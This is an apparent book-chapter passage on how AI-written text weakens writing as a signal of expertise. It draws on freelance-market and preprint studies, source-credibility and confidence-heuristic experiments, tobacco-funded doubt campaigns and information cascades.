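Data from a real market can show whether readers adjust to AI text when nobody labels it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, including nearly two years before ChatGPT's release.

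To measure how closely each proposal responded to the particular job, the researchers had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if the worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application. In a small sample, the model's judgements differed from a human reader's about as much as two human readers' judgements differed from each other.

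Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring highly. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in a proposal's chance of success as a bid about $26 lower, when the average bid was about $149. General quality didn't measurably help once tailoring was taken into account, so employers weren't simply rewarding polish. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert conclude that tailoring worked as a signal of effort in Spence's sense.

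In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that wrote tailored proposals with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in score was worth only about $15 to employers, and a high score no longer predicted that the job would be finished well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers could no longer tell from the proposal how long it had taken.

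These observations come from comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT, and more than the writing changed between them. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers had more to read as well as less reason to believe it.

The paper's best-known numbers come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and costs. They then removed written signals, so that simulated employers could see only prices and background information such as a worker's country and reputation. These employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for weaker workers.

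The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless and nothing else changes, whereas the actual fall from $26 to $15 was only partial. The simulated loss is also large partly because abler workers in this market tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win by cutting their prices, and because background information explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. A patient who can look a doctor up in a medical register has a much better substitute for written signals.

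*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same website with a stronger design. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the new tool, so the researchers could compare how workers with and without access changed after its launch. Access made cover letters more tailored, and it helped workers who had previously written generic ones the most. Across the market, the link between tailoring and employer replies weakened by 52%. For letters written without the tool, it weakened by 36%, so workers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they apparently gave less weight to tailoring in everyone's letters.

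Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputations on the website, which AI couldn't generate. The link between reputation and getting a reply grew by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch. This suggests that employers with other information can lose much of one signal without the market visibly getting worse, at least for a while. It doesn't contradict the simulation, which removed the signal completely.

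### Complex prose and weak papers

Scientific papers provide a test with readers who are actual experts. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three archives covering the physical, biological and social sciences.

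To detect AI use, the researchers collected abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared word frequencies in the two sets and flagged later abstracts that were closer to the AI versions. They counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged paper onwards. From then on, authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, depending on the archive. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% in biology. This fits the idea that AI helps people whose English held them back, but it doesn't show that readers judged their work more accurately.

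Kusumegi and colleagues then asked whether complex writing went with good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and counted a paper as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

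The detection method uses only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used AI, and misses people who edit the output heavily. If the most careful authors also edit the most, many good AI-assisted papers will have been classed as human-written, which would exaggerate the reversal. Reviewers may also have come to dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot, in which case their judgements partly reflect taste. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and their data predate much better models. Still, the reversal appeared in all three archives and with several measures of complexity, which makes it good evidence that one rule for judging papers had stopped working.

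AI doesn't necessarily make research worse. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) presents a model in which making papers easier to polish can reduce the amount of useful work, because authors put more effort into presentation and less into substance. But AI also frees up authors' time, and if it frees up enough, the effort they put into substance doesn't fall. AI that makes the research itself easier also helps offset any loss of useful work.

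### When readers fall back on reputation

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge papers by the writing will rely on the author's pedigree and university instead. That would undo some of the good AI does for outsiders. Reviewers already tended to favor prestigious authors. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65% of those who saw the same paper with only the junior co-author's name.

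In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) shows how easier writing could lead there even if every reader is rational. Authors in his model differ in reputation, which is the probability that their papers are correct. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it, or use some of their limited time to check it. Checking makes most sense for authors with middling reputations, because a paper by an unknown author probably isn't worth the time and one by a star probably doesn't need it.

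Suppose an author's reputation is the probability that their result is correct, and that a reader gains 1 from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If checking a result takes time worth 0.2, readers ignore authors with reputations below 20%, trust those at 90% or above, and check everyone in between. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same hours, so the time a check takes becomes more valuable. Once that time is worth 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. When writing takes no effort, readers check almost no papers, trust everyone above 67% and ignore everyone below. They then miss correct results from outsiders and accept mistakes from established authors that a check would have caught.

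The result reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. Readers then check more authors at both ends, including unknown ones. Kuhle's model doesn't predict which effort will fall faster. In mathematics, there is reason to expect that it will be checking, because AI can write proofs in a form computers can verify. It is much harder to see how AI could make it quick and easy to check whether a new supplement works, since somebody has to give it to patients and wait.

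Readers could also ask an AI to summarise all the papers, but copied opinions can make the summary wrong. Suppose independent papers are right 80% of the time, and the rest repeat one AI's wrong answer. A summary that reports the majority view will still be right if the copies make up less than 37.5% of the literature, but above that share it will be wrong for everyone who asks.

### Could good writing become a signal again?

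Some economists think signals can remain informative despite AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a case in which AI helps weaker senders more than stronger ones and readers can't see who used it. Strong senders can often still prove themselves by producing something better than weak senders find worthwhile to imitate. When two or more AI companies offer the same tool, competition drives its price down to cost, and in the resulting equilibrium readers can tell strong senders from weak ones. A monopolist may prefer to set its prices so that weak senders buy the tool and readers can't tell them from strong ones.

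But strong senders may have to spend more, as Spence's example can illustrate. Before AI, the lowest bar that keeps less able workers out is 1, and reaching it costs an able worker 0.5. Suppose AI cuts the cost per unit from 1 to 0.5 for the less able and from 0.5 to 0.4 for the able. The bar then has to rise to 2, and reaching it costs an able worker 0.8. Employers still learn exactly who is able, but able workers are worse off even though each unit costs them less. Cetemen and Ozdenoren reach a similar conclusion about early careers, where weaker workers who buy AI output can force the strongest to work harder than they did before AI.

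These models usefully correct the idea that AI must destroy written signals, but they assume that strong senders keep some advantage when everyone uses AI and that readers can recognise better and better work. Neither assumption is safe for proposals on Freelancer.com, because there is a limit to how closely a proposal can be tailored to a 90-word job post. They are even less safe for medical advice to the public. A specialist might see that one explanation of chemotherapy is far deeper than another, but to most patients both will sound like a doctor.

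Vaccari's model also includes evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Strong senders use it first and add written work only if they need to. Medicine already uses similar evidence, since candidates for a licence sit supervised exams and the result goes into a public register. But more checking may not help. In one version of the model, raising the minimum checking capacity required leads the AI company to switch from serving strong senders to serving weak ones, and readers end up knowing less.

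### From employers to the public

Employers and reviewers probably cope better than the public would. They judge many people for the same purpose, they have money or reputation at stake, and they sometimes find out how their choices turned out. Experience seems to matter. Cui and colleagues found that employers who had hired on Freelancer.com before the tool arrived cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for employers who had not. Most people choosing whom to believe about cancer are more like the second group, and many have even less experience. An employer usually sees dozens of applications side by side and may notice that they have all become suspiciously good, while someone who comes across Dr Gómez sees one video. Patients also often can't tell whether advice worked, while an employer usually finds out when a website doesn't work.

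On the other hand, the public may have had less to lose. If readers with hiring and investing experience could barely tell experts from non-experts by their writing before ChatGPT, laypeople probably couldn't do much better. Patients also judge expertise by things that none of these studies varied, such as a title, a white coat or a friend's recommendation. And patients mostly want to know whether the advice is true, while employers read a cover letter to learn about the person who wrote it. A layperson who uses AI to explain a sound medical guideline seems more expert than they are but still gives good advice.

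Spence's mechanism applies to the public too, but the effect sizes don't carry over. The finding that readers weren't fooled on average doesn't carry over either, because those readers knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

If the public responds as employers did, by relying more on reputation, a known name will be one of the few cues that still persuade people. People selling false cures will then have more reason to impersonate someone famous, as the makers of the Sanjay Gupta deepfakes did.

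## Laboratory experiments on credentials and confidence

If writing that is easy to produce makes people fall back on names and titles, it matters how much a name or title alone affects what they believe. Psychologists test this by giving everyone the same text and changing only its apparent author, so any difference in belief must come from the source.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran an early experiment of this kind on students in a history course at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and had them read four short articles. The topics were whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who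 was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas.

Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it under *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In the survey, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

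Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away. The net shift was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, scoring 84% and 81.5% on a quiz, so the source's name affected whether they accepted the position, not how much they learned. Students who hadn't already agreed with an article were also more likely to think the facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the source (50%) than when they didn't (37%).

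The effect varied a lot by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net shift of 36%, while *Pravda*'s produced none. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted produced a slightly larger shift than *Fortune* magazine, perhaps because she seemed to know about films.

The main analysis covers only the 61 students who came to class on all three occasions, each of whom read four articles. Every article had a named source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trusting a source from the effect of distrusting one. Hovland and Weiss thought most of the difference came from students rejecting the distrusted sources. If so, the 16-point gap overstates how much a fake doctor gains from his title, because without it he would be a stranger, and people distrust most strangers less than Yale students distrusted *Pravda* in 1951.

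### What is left after a month

Hovland and Weiss questioned the same students again four weeks later. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. This left net shifts of about 12% and 14% respectively, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect.

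Most of the students could still name the sources when asked, so forgetting who had written what probably does not explain the result. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people stop connecting a claim with its source unless something reminds them. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some participants, three weeks after a talk, who had given it. The gap between the credible and the non-credible speaker was 0.75 standard deviations among participants who were reminded and 0.02 among those who were not.

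Later experiments often failed to find a sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that agreement with discredited messages rose by only 0.08 standard deviations over time, while agreement with credible ones fell by 0.21. So the gap between the two closes mainly because people lose the beliefs they took from trusted sources. The rise was larger when the arguments had made a strong first impression and when people learned only after the message that they should doubt its source.

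In an experiment by Charles Gruder and colleagues, which the review includes, a message was followed by a note that restated its conclusion and declared it wrong, much as someone might watch a video and later read a fact-check. Agreement with the message still grew by 0.23 standard deviations afterwards, though the sample was too small to rule out no change. A viewer who finds out that Dr Gómez doesn't exist might therefore remember, weeks later, only that certain fruits are supposed to fight cancer.

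A credential can also keep influencing people for longer than the argument does. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) reports an experiment in which 215 students saw campaign material from an invented student party. Some saw credible candidates make weak promises, such as a webcam in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home. Others saw candidates who weren't credible make strong promises. The researchers then asked questions that drew attention either to the candidates or to the promises.

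About 45 minutes later, students who had thought about the credible candidates liked the party more than they had at first, despite its weak promises. A third experiment found a similar increase over two weeks on a different topic. Albarracín and colleagues explain that people rebuild an opinion from whatever they remember best. A video that keeps a doctor's face and white coat on screen probably makes the doctor easier to remember than the reasons given, so the doctor's influence may not fade as Oppenheimer's did.

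### How large the effect is

Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of research and concluded that highly credible sources generally persuade people more than less credible ones do. But under some conditions, high credibility made a source less persuasive. In a 1978 experiment by Brian Sternthal and colleagues, people who already favoured a proposal supported it more after hearing from a moderately credible source than from a highly credible one. One explanation is that they relied on the highly credible source to make the case and thought of fewer supporting reasons themselves.

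*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets, with 4,502 participants in total, from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice. On average, people who heard a message from a credible source agreed with it more than those who heard it from a non-credible one, by 0.35 standard deviations at first and 0.21 later. A difference of 0.35 means that the average person in the credible-source group agreed more than about 64% of the other group, compared with 50% if the source made no difference.

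The average combines audiences that responded very differently. Among people who had no existing opinion on the topic and knew little about it, the effect was 0.75, meaning the average person who heard the credible source agreed more strongly than about 77% of those who didn't. Among people who already had an opinion, it was between 0.24 and 0.33. The larger effect also faded fastest, dropping to 0.35 by the second measurement. The original studies often hadn't asked whether participants had an opinion, so coders judged from the topic whether they were likely to have one. Many of the topics on which coders assumed no opinion were fictitious products or organisations.

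Most people who come across Dr Gómez have probably never wondered whether four particular fruits starve cancer cells, which puts them closer to the group with the large effect. But 0.75 is an overestimate for them, because Kumkale and colleagues compared a credible source with a discredited one, as Hovland and Weiss did, and left out experiments in which participants hadn't noticed that one source was supposed to be more credible. On a busy feed, many viewers may not notice a credential, which may be one reason Simmonds and colleagues, reviewing health claims on social media, found that experts were only marginally more persuasive than nonexperts.

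### Following the source or weighing the argument

People rely on the source of a claim more in some situations than in others. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people judge a claim by its arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's title, and may not think about the arguments. The researchers expected people to take the central route when an issue affects them personally, since thinking takes effort and nobody can examine every message.

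They tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student listened to a recording that argued for a compulsory exam in the final year. The researchers varied three things:

- **Relevance.** Some students heard that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it would affect them. Others heard that it would take ten years.
- **Expertise.** The supposed author was either a national commission on higher education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school.
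- **Arguments.** The strong version used statistics and other data. The weak one relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who took such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

The table gives the students' average support for the exam in standard deviations. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert author | High-school authors | Difference |
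| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

When the exam would affect them, students were swayed by the arguments and hardly at all by who had made them. When it wouldn't, the author mattered more, and students even gave somewhat more support to weak arguments from experts than to strong ones from schoolchildren, though this difference could be due to chance. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since each cell had only about 18 students and the finding that expertise mattered more when relevance was low was barely statistically significant. Still, Petty and Cacioppo built an influential theory, the elaboration likelihood model, on these two routes to persuasion. The theory is consistent with the larger effect that Kumkale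 and colleagues found among people with little knowledge.

A woman with cancer is not safe from Dr Gómez just because the subject matters so much to her, since the central route requires ability as well as motivation. The students knew what exams were like, but a patient may think hard about whether fruit sugar feeds a tumour and still have no way to tell. The title may then be the best evidence she has.

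The central route also doesn't involve checking whether the evidence is true. Petty and colleagues chose the strong arguments by asking other students which ones prompted favourable thoughts. A made-up statistic would have done as well as a real one on that test, so an impostor who can produce plausible evidence may persuade careful listeners too.

Strong arguments also made their author seem more qualified. Students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The rating rose only from 5.7 to 6.8 when the author was a Princeton professor's commission instead of schoolchildren. People apparently infer expertise from what someone says at least as readily as from a title, which helps both experts without titles and frauds with convincing arguments.

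### Statements that mean nothing

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) gave 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of impressive-sounding nonsense, which participants could judge only by their source. One passage came with the name and photograph of a scientist in front of a chalkboard, and the other with those of a spiritual guru against a background of stars. The researchers randomly assigned the passages to the two men. The title of their paper, *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, refers to people who accept that *E* = *mc*² because Einstein said so, without knowing what it means.

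On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's. The researchers had expected no overall difference, because they thought religious people would favour the guru as much as others favoured the scientist. Religious participants did show a smaller preference for the scientist, but the scientist's overall rating was higher in all 24 countries. In ratings of the first passage each person read, made before they could compare the two men, the difference was 0.83 points.

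Participants also spent slightly longer on the scientist's passage, a median of 28.3 seconds compared with 27.0, though they remembered its words no better. Respect for a source may therefore lead people to try harder to find meaning, even in a passage that has none.

Participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale 76% of the time, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures may overstate their gullibility, because the median rating was the midpoint itself, and Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that people may choose it when they don't know. Participants also had nothing to gain from being right. And they could reasonably suppose that a physicist's baffling statement meant something, since many true statements in physics baffle laypeople.

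Like Hovland and Weiss's experiment, this one had no condition in which people saw the passages without a source. The stars shown with the guru may therefore have lowered his ratings more than the chalkboard raised the scientist's. Ratings of the guru also varied more between people and countries than ratings of the scientist did. Because every passage was meaningless, the study measured how ready people were to believe, but couldn't measure how well they tell sense from nonsense.

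*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) is much more famous but provides weaker evidence. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. He spoke in person to a small group of mental health professionals and educators, and two more groups watched a recording. The 55 people in the three audiences gave mostly favourable answers on a questionnaire about the lecture.

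The Dr Fox study had no comparison group, although many people cite it as proof that a title and a confident manner can fool even professionals. No audience heard the same lecture from a man without a title, or from a dull speaker, or with real content in it, so the favourable answers might reflect the title, the jokes or politeness to a guest. The questionnaire mostly asked about the presentation, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and didn't test whether anyone came to believe anything he said. The listeners were professionals, but they had no special knowledge of game theory.

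Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the Dr Fox study in 2014 with the original film. Students again gave the lecture good ratings, but when the researchers asked directly whether they had learned anything, they didn't think they had. Enjoyment alone may still help supplement marketers, if people who enjoy a video also share it.

### Whose credentials count

The scientist in the Einstein study talked about nothing in particular, so nobody had a reason to dislike his conclusion. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested what happens when people do have one. In their experiment, which Anderson cites, people were far more likely to accept a well-credentialed author as an expert on climate change when his conclusion suited their values.

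About 1,500 American adults took part in the study and saw the invented author's photograph and CV. The study also covered nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The researchers found a similar pattern on both topics, with participants more willing to recognise an expert who agreed with their outlook.

Kahan and colleagues interpret this as people protecting the beliefs of their group, but ordinary reasoning about credibility could explain at least part of it. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a risk is low, and thinks that experts are right nine times in ten while impostors only guess. He sees an author's CV and believes there is an 80% chance that the author is a real expert. If the author then calls the risk high, by Bayes' theorem the man should lower his 80% estimate to 59%. If the author calls it low, he should raise the estimate to 87%. Even without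 any group loyalty, he would treat a claim he finds improbable as evidence against the person making it, as a sensible viewer would with a doctor who recommends fruit as a treatment for cancer.

The experiment can't easily separate these two explanations. Under either one, people who start out wrong will reject the experts who could correct them and accept the ones who agree with them. A fake expert who confirms an audience's beliefs therefore needs less impressive credentials than a real expert who contradicts them.

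### The confidence heuristic

Listeners also take a speaker's certainty as a sign that the speaker is right, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). Participants compared two hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would go up. One adviser's estimates were moderate and well calibrated, and the other's were extreme and overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

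An invented example shows why it is a mistake to trust an adviser more for sounding surer. Suppose two advisers each call 7 stocks out of 10 correctly, but she says she is 70% sure of each call and he says he is 95% sure. A standard scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the adviser was right, 0 if not) and averages the results, so a lower score is better. She scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and he scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. An investor who relies on his stated confidence would expect him to be wrong 5% of the time, but he is wrong 30% of the time.

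Trusting the more confident speaker is often reasonable because certainty and knowledge often go together. A doctor who recognises a rash, for example, can honestly be surer than one who doesn't. A listener should follow the more confident speaker if speakers report their confidence honestly and are reasonably calibrated, but people can also claim to be certain without knowing anything about the subject.

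### When confident people get caught

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had participants judge witnesses in legal cases. Participants found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one as long as no errors came to light. When some participants learned that the witness had got a detail wrong, the error hurt the witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of that detail. A witness who had admitted to doubts could then seem more credible than a confident one.

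So people find confident speakers more credible, but they also use a speaker's mistakes to judge how reliable that confidence is. A witness who was unsure about a detail she got wrong has shown that she knows the limits of her memory, so a juror has reason to believe her when she does sound sure. The juror has little reason to trust the confidence of a witness who was certain about the mistake. The participants could make this judgment only because the experimenters told them about the error, as the opposing lawyer would in a trial.

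Outside a courtroom, people usually have to find out for themselves how accurate an adviser has been. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun studied how people respond to confident advisers when this information is provided and when it is not. In their first experiment, participants learned how accurate their advisers had been, and they gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. In the second, information about accuracy was either unavailable or cost something to get, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

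Participants were also less interested in paying for an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. Confidence therefore helps a bad adviser both by persuading people and by making them less likely to check the record that would expose him.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let *g* be what a speaker gains by sounding certain, *e* the share of claims the speaker gets wrong, *q* the chance that listeners discover a given error, and *L* the loss of credibility when they do. Sounding certain pays if

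*g* > *e* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose *g* is 1 and *L* is 5. A real expert who is wrong 10% of the time loses at most 0.5 per claim on average, even if listeners discover every error. This is less than *g*, so she always gains by sounding certain. An impostor who is wrong 60% of the time loses an average of 3 per claim if listeners discover every error, so he should hedge or keep quiet. Confidence is then a signal of the kind Spence described. But if listeners discover only one error in ten, the impostor's expected loss drops to 0.3. He then also gains by sounding as certain as the expert, and listeners can't use confidence to tell them apart.

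The chance of being found out depends heavily on the subject. If a weather forecaster wrongly promises sunshine, the public knows by the next day. Someone who falsely promises that fruit will prevent cancer may never be contradicted, because most viewers wouldn't have developed cancer soon anyway, and patients who die can't report that the advice failed. The loss *L* can also be close to zero for a person who runs a fake profile, since he can abandon it and open another under a new name, which a licensed doctor can't do.

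These experiments used short tasks with unfamiliar or hypothetical advisers, and participants knew they were supposed to evaluate the advisers. They don't show how much sounding certain adds to people's trust in a doctor they have followed for months. They do suggest that whether the public rewards overconfidence is too broad a question, because people punish overconfidence when they can see the mistake but seldom check for mistakes themselves.

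### Sweeping statements

Scientists can sound more certain than their evidence allows without using a word like "definitely". For example, *Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events* doesn't specify how many people benefit, or which ones. Linguists call such a statement a generic. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine, interpreted generics.

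Participants rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. They saw each conclusion in one of three randomly assigned versions: generic, past tense ("reduced") or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Laypeople gave the generic versions higher ratings than specialists did, both for how many people the conclusion applied to (by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers) and for credibility (by 0.22 and 0.24 points). A researcher who writes a generic conclusion but means "in the patients we studied, on average" may therefore give the public a broader and firmer claim than she intended.

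Participants overall rated the past-tense version slightly more credible than the generic one, by 0.05 points, so bolder wording was not always more credible. But psychologists and biomedical researchers favored the past tense more than laypeople did, so the public may hardly reward this kind of care. Hedged versions scored 0.14 points lower than generic ones, a small difference that fits the confidence heuristic.

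Participants had different views when Peters and colleagues asked how a researcher should report a typical result. 64% of the human participants chose "the study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic, which many called overconfident. Some said that "might" was almost uninformative, since anyone can say that a treatment might work. The hedged versions used both "suggests" and "might", so the lower score may come mainly from "might". People seem to approve of caution when asked about it, but they won't necessarily give a cautious claim more weight when they meet one.

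The laypeople in this study had at most an undergraduate degree, and many had one, so the wider public may differ more from specialists. The study also didn't assess whether each claim was justified. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave lower ratings, but these weren't necessarily more accurate, and the laypeople may have been right to trust some well-established results more.

### Does scepticism about news protect people?

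In most of these experiments, people seem easy to sway, but Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found that people tell true news from false fairly well and lean towards scepticism. The findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. A credential can raise belief in a claim from very low to fairly low, which counts as persuasion in an experiment even though the person still doesn't believe the claim.

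The meta-analysis provides little evidence, however, about claims whose only support is a credential. Readers can usually judge a headline partly by whether it fits what they know about politicians, vaccines or the weather. The false headlines were also ones that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, so many of them were probably striking. Most readers have no such clues for a claim that some compound in a fruit blocks a tumour's supply of glucose, so they can judge it only by the man in the white coat who makes it.

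None of the experiments on credentials measured discernment. Hovland and Weiss, like Petty and colleagues, used matters of opinion or prediction on which a student could reasonably take either side. Kahan and colleagues used political disputes, and Hoogeveen and colleagues used nonsense. Measuring discernment would require true and false technical claims that laypeople find equally plausible, each presented with a real credential, with a fake one and with none.

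For a rough estimate of what such a study might find, suppose fake credentials appeared only on false claims and raised belief in them by 0.35 standard deviations, the average effect in Kumkale and colleagues' analysis. If people were otherwise as good at judging those claims as they are at judging news, the gap in belief between true and false claims would shrink from the 1.12 standard deviations in Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis to about 0.77. People would be worse at telling the two apart but would still believe true claims more on average. If they couldn't judge the claims at all, the gap would start at zero, and even a small effect from fake credentials would make them believe the false claims more than the true ones.

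## How mistaken expert claims spread, and whether supply is the limit

Most of the experiments on credentials showed each reader a single message. Outside the laboratory, people can also see who else believes a claim, so anyone spreading a false claim has a reason to make experts seem to agree with it, or at least to disagree with each other. Companies and campaigners were paying to create these impressions decades before generative AI.

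### Buying the look of a dispute

In January 1954, American tobacco companies responded to new evidence that smoking causes lung cancer with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that the authorities didn't agree on the cause of the disease and promised to pay for research. They hired Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run a leading cancer charity, to direct that research. Over the next four decades, the committee they set up and its successor gave scientists roughly $300 million. Much of the work was sound, but a lot of it concerned other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity, so the companies could cite it as a sign that the question was still open. In 2006, a US federal judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

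The Oregon Petition, the statement against the climate consensus that Anderson looked into, cost far less because it required little more than a mass mailing. Frederick Seitz, a past president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter. He had earlier directed a $45 million research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

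Each campaign needed only enough impressive names to suggest that scientists were divided, not the support of most scientists. A language model could have written the advertisement, the letter and the report that imitated a journal article, but it couldn't have given anyone Seitz's career. It is hard to say how many people either campaign convinced. Addiction and a great deal of cigarette advertising, for example, also kept people smoking.

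### How sensible people copy a mistake

A false consensus can also form without a sponsor. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to recommend a new supplement, which doesn't work. Each has a private clue, such as how her own patients did, that is right two times in three. She can see what earlier doctors recommended, but not their clues. Each doctor starts out thinking the supplement is as likely to work as not, and if her evidence is evenly balanced, she goes with her own clue. The first two clues happen to be misleading.

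| Doctor | Her own clue | Odds that it works, from earlier doctors | Odds after adding her clue | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | It works | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Recommends |
| 2nd | It works | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Recommends |
| 3rd | It doesn't | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Recommends |
| 4th | It doesn't | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Recommends |
| 100th | It doesn't | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Recommends |

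The third doctor's clue is correct, but the two earlier recommendations outweigh it, so she recommends the supplement too. The fourth doctor realises that the third would have done so whatever her clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from her recommendation and faces the same choice. The same is true of every doctor after that, and ninety-eight correct clues could go unused.

The first two clues are both misleading one time in nine. If they conflict, the third doctor is in the same position as the first, and in the long run one sequence in five ends in a wrong cascade. Copying is still sensible for each doctor, because she would be wrong one time in three if she relied only on her own clue. But if 101 doctors had voted on their private clues, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. A patient who sees a hundred doctors agree has only as much evidence as two doctors'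 clues would provide. Goldman recommends discounting followers in this way.

Cascades are fragile for the same reason. A published trial that favored the opposite conclusion with odds of 9 to 1 would outweigh the 4 to 1 odds and change the next doctor's decision.

They are also easy to start on purpose, since an impostor needs only the first two places in the queue. Suspicion gives limited protection. If everyone knows that half of the claimed doctors are fakes who recommend everything, each recommendation shifts the odds by only 1.25 to 1, and it takes four recommendations instead of two to outweigh a contrary clue. Someone who generates accounts with AI can add the extra two at almost no cost.

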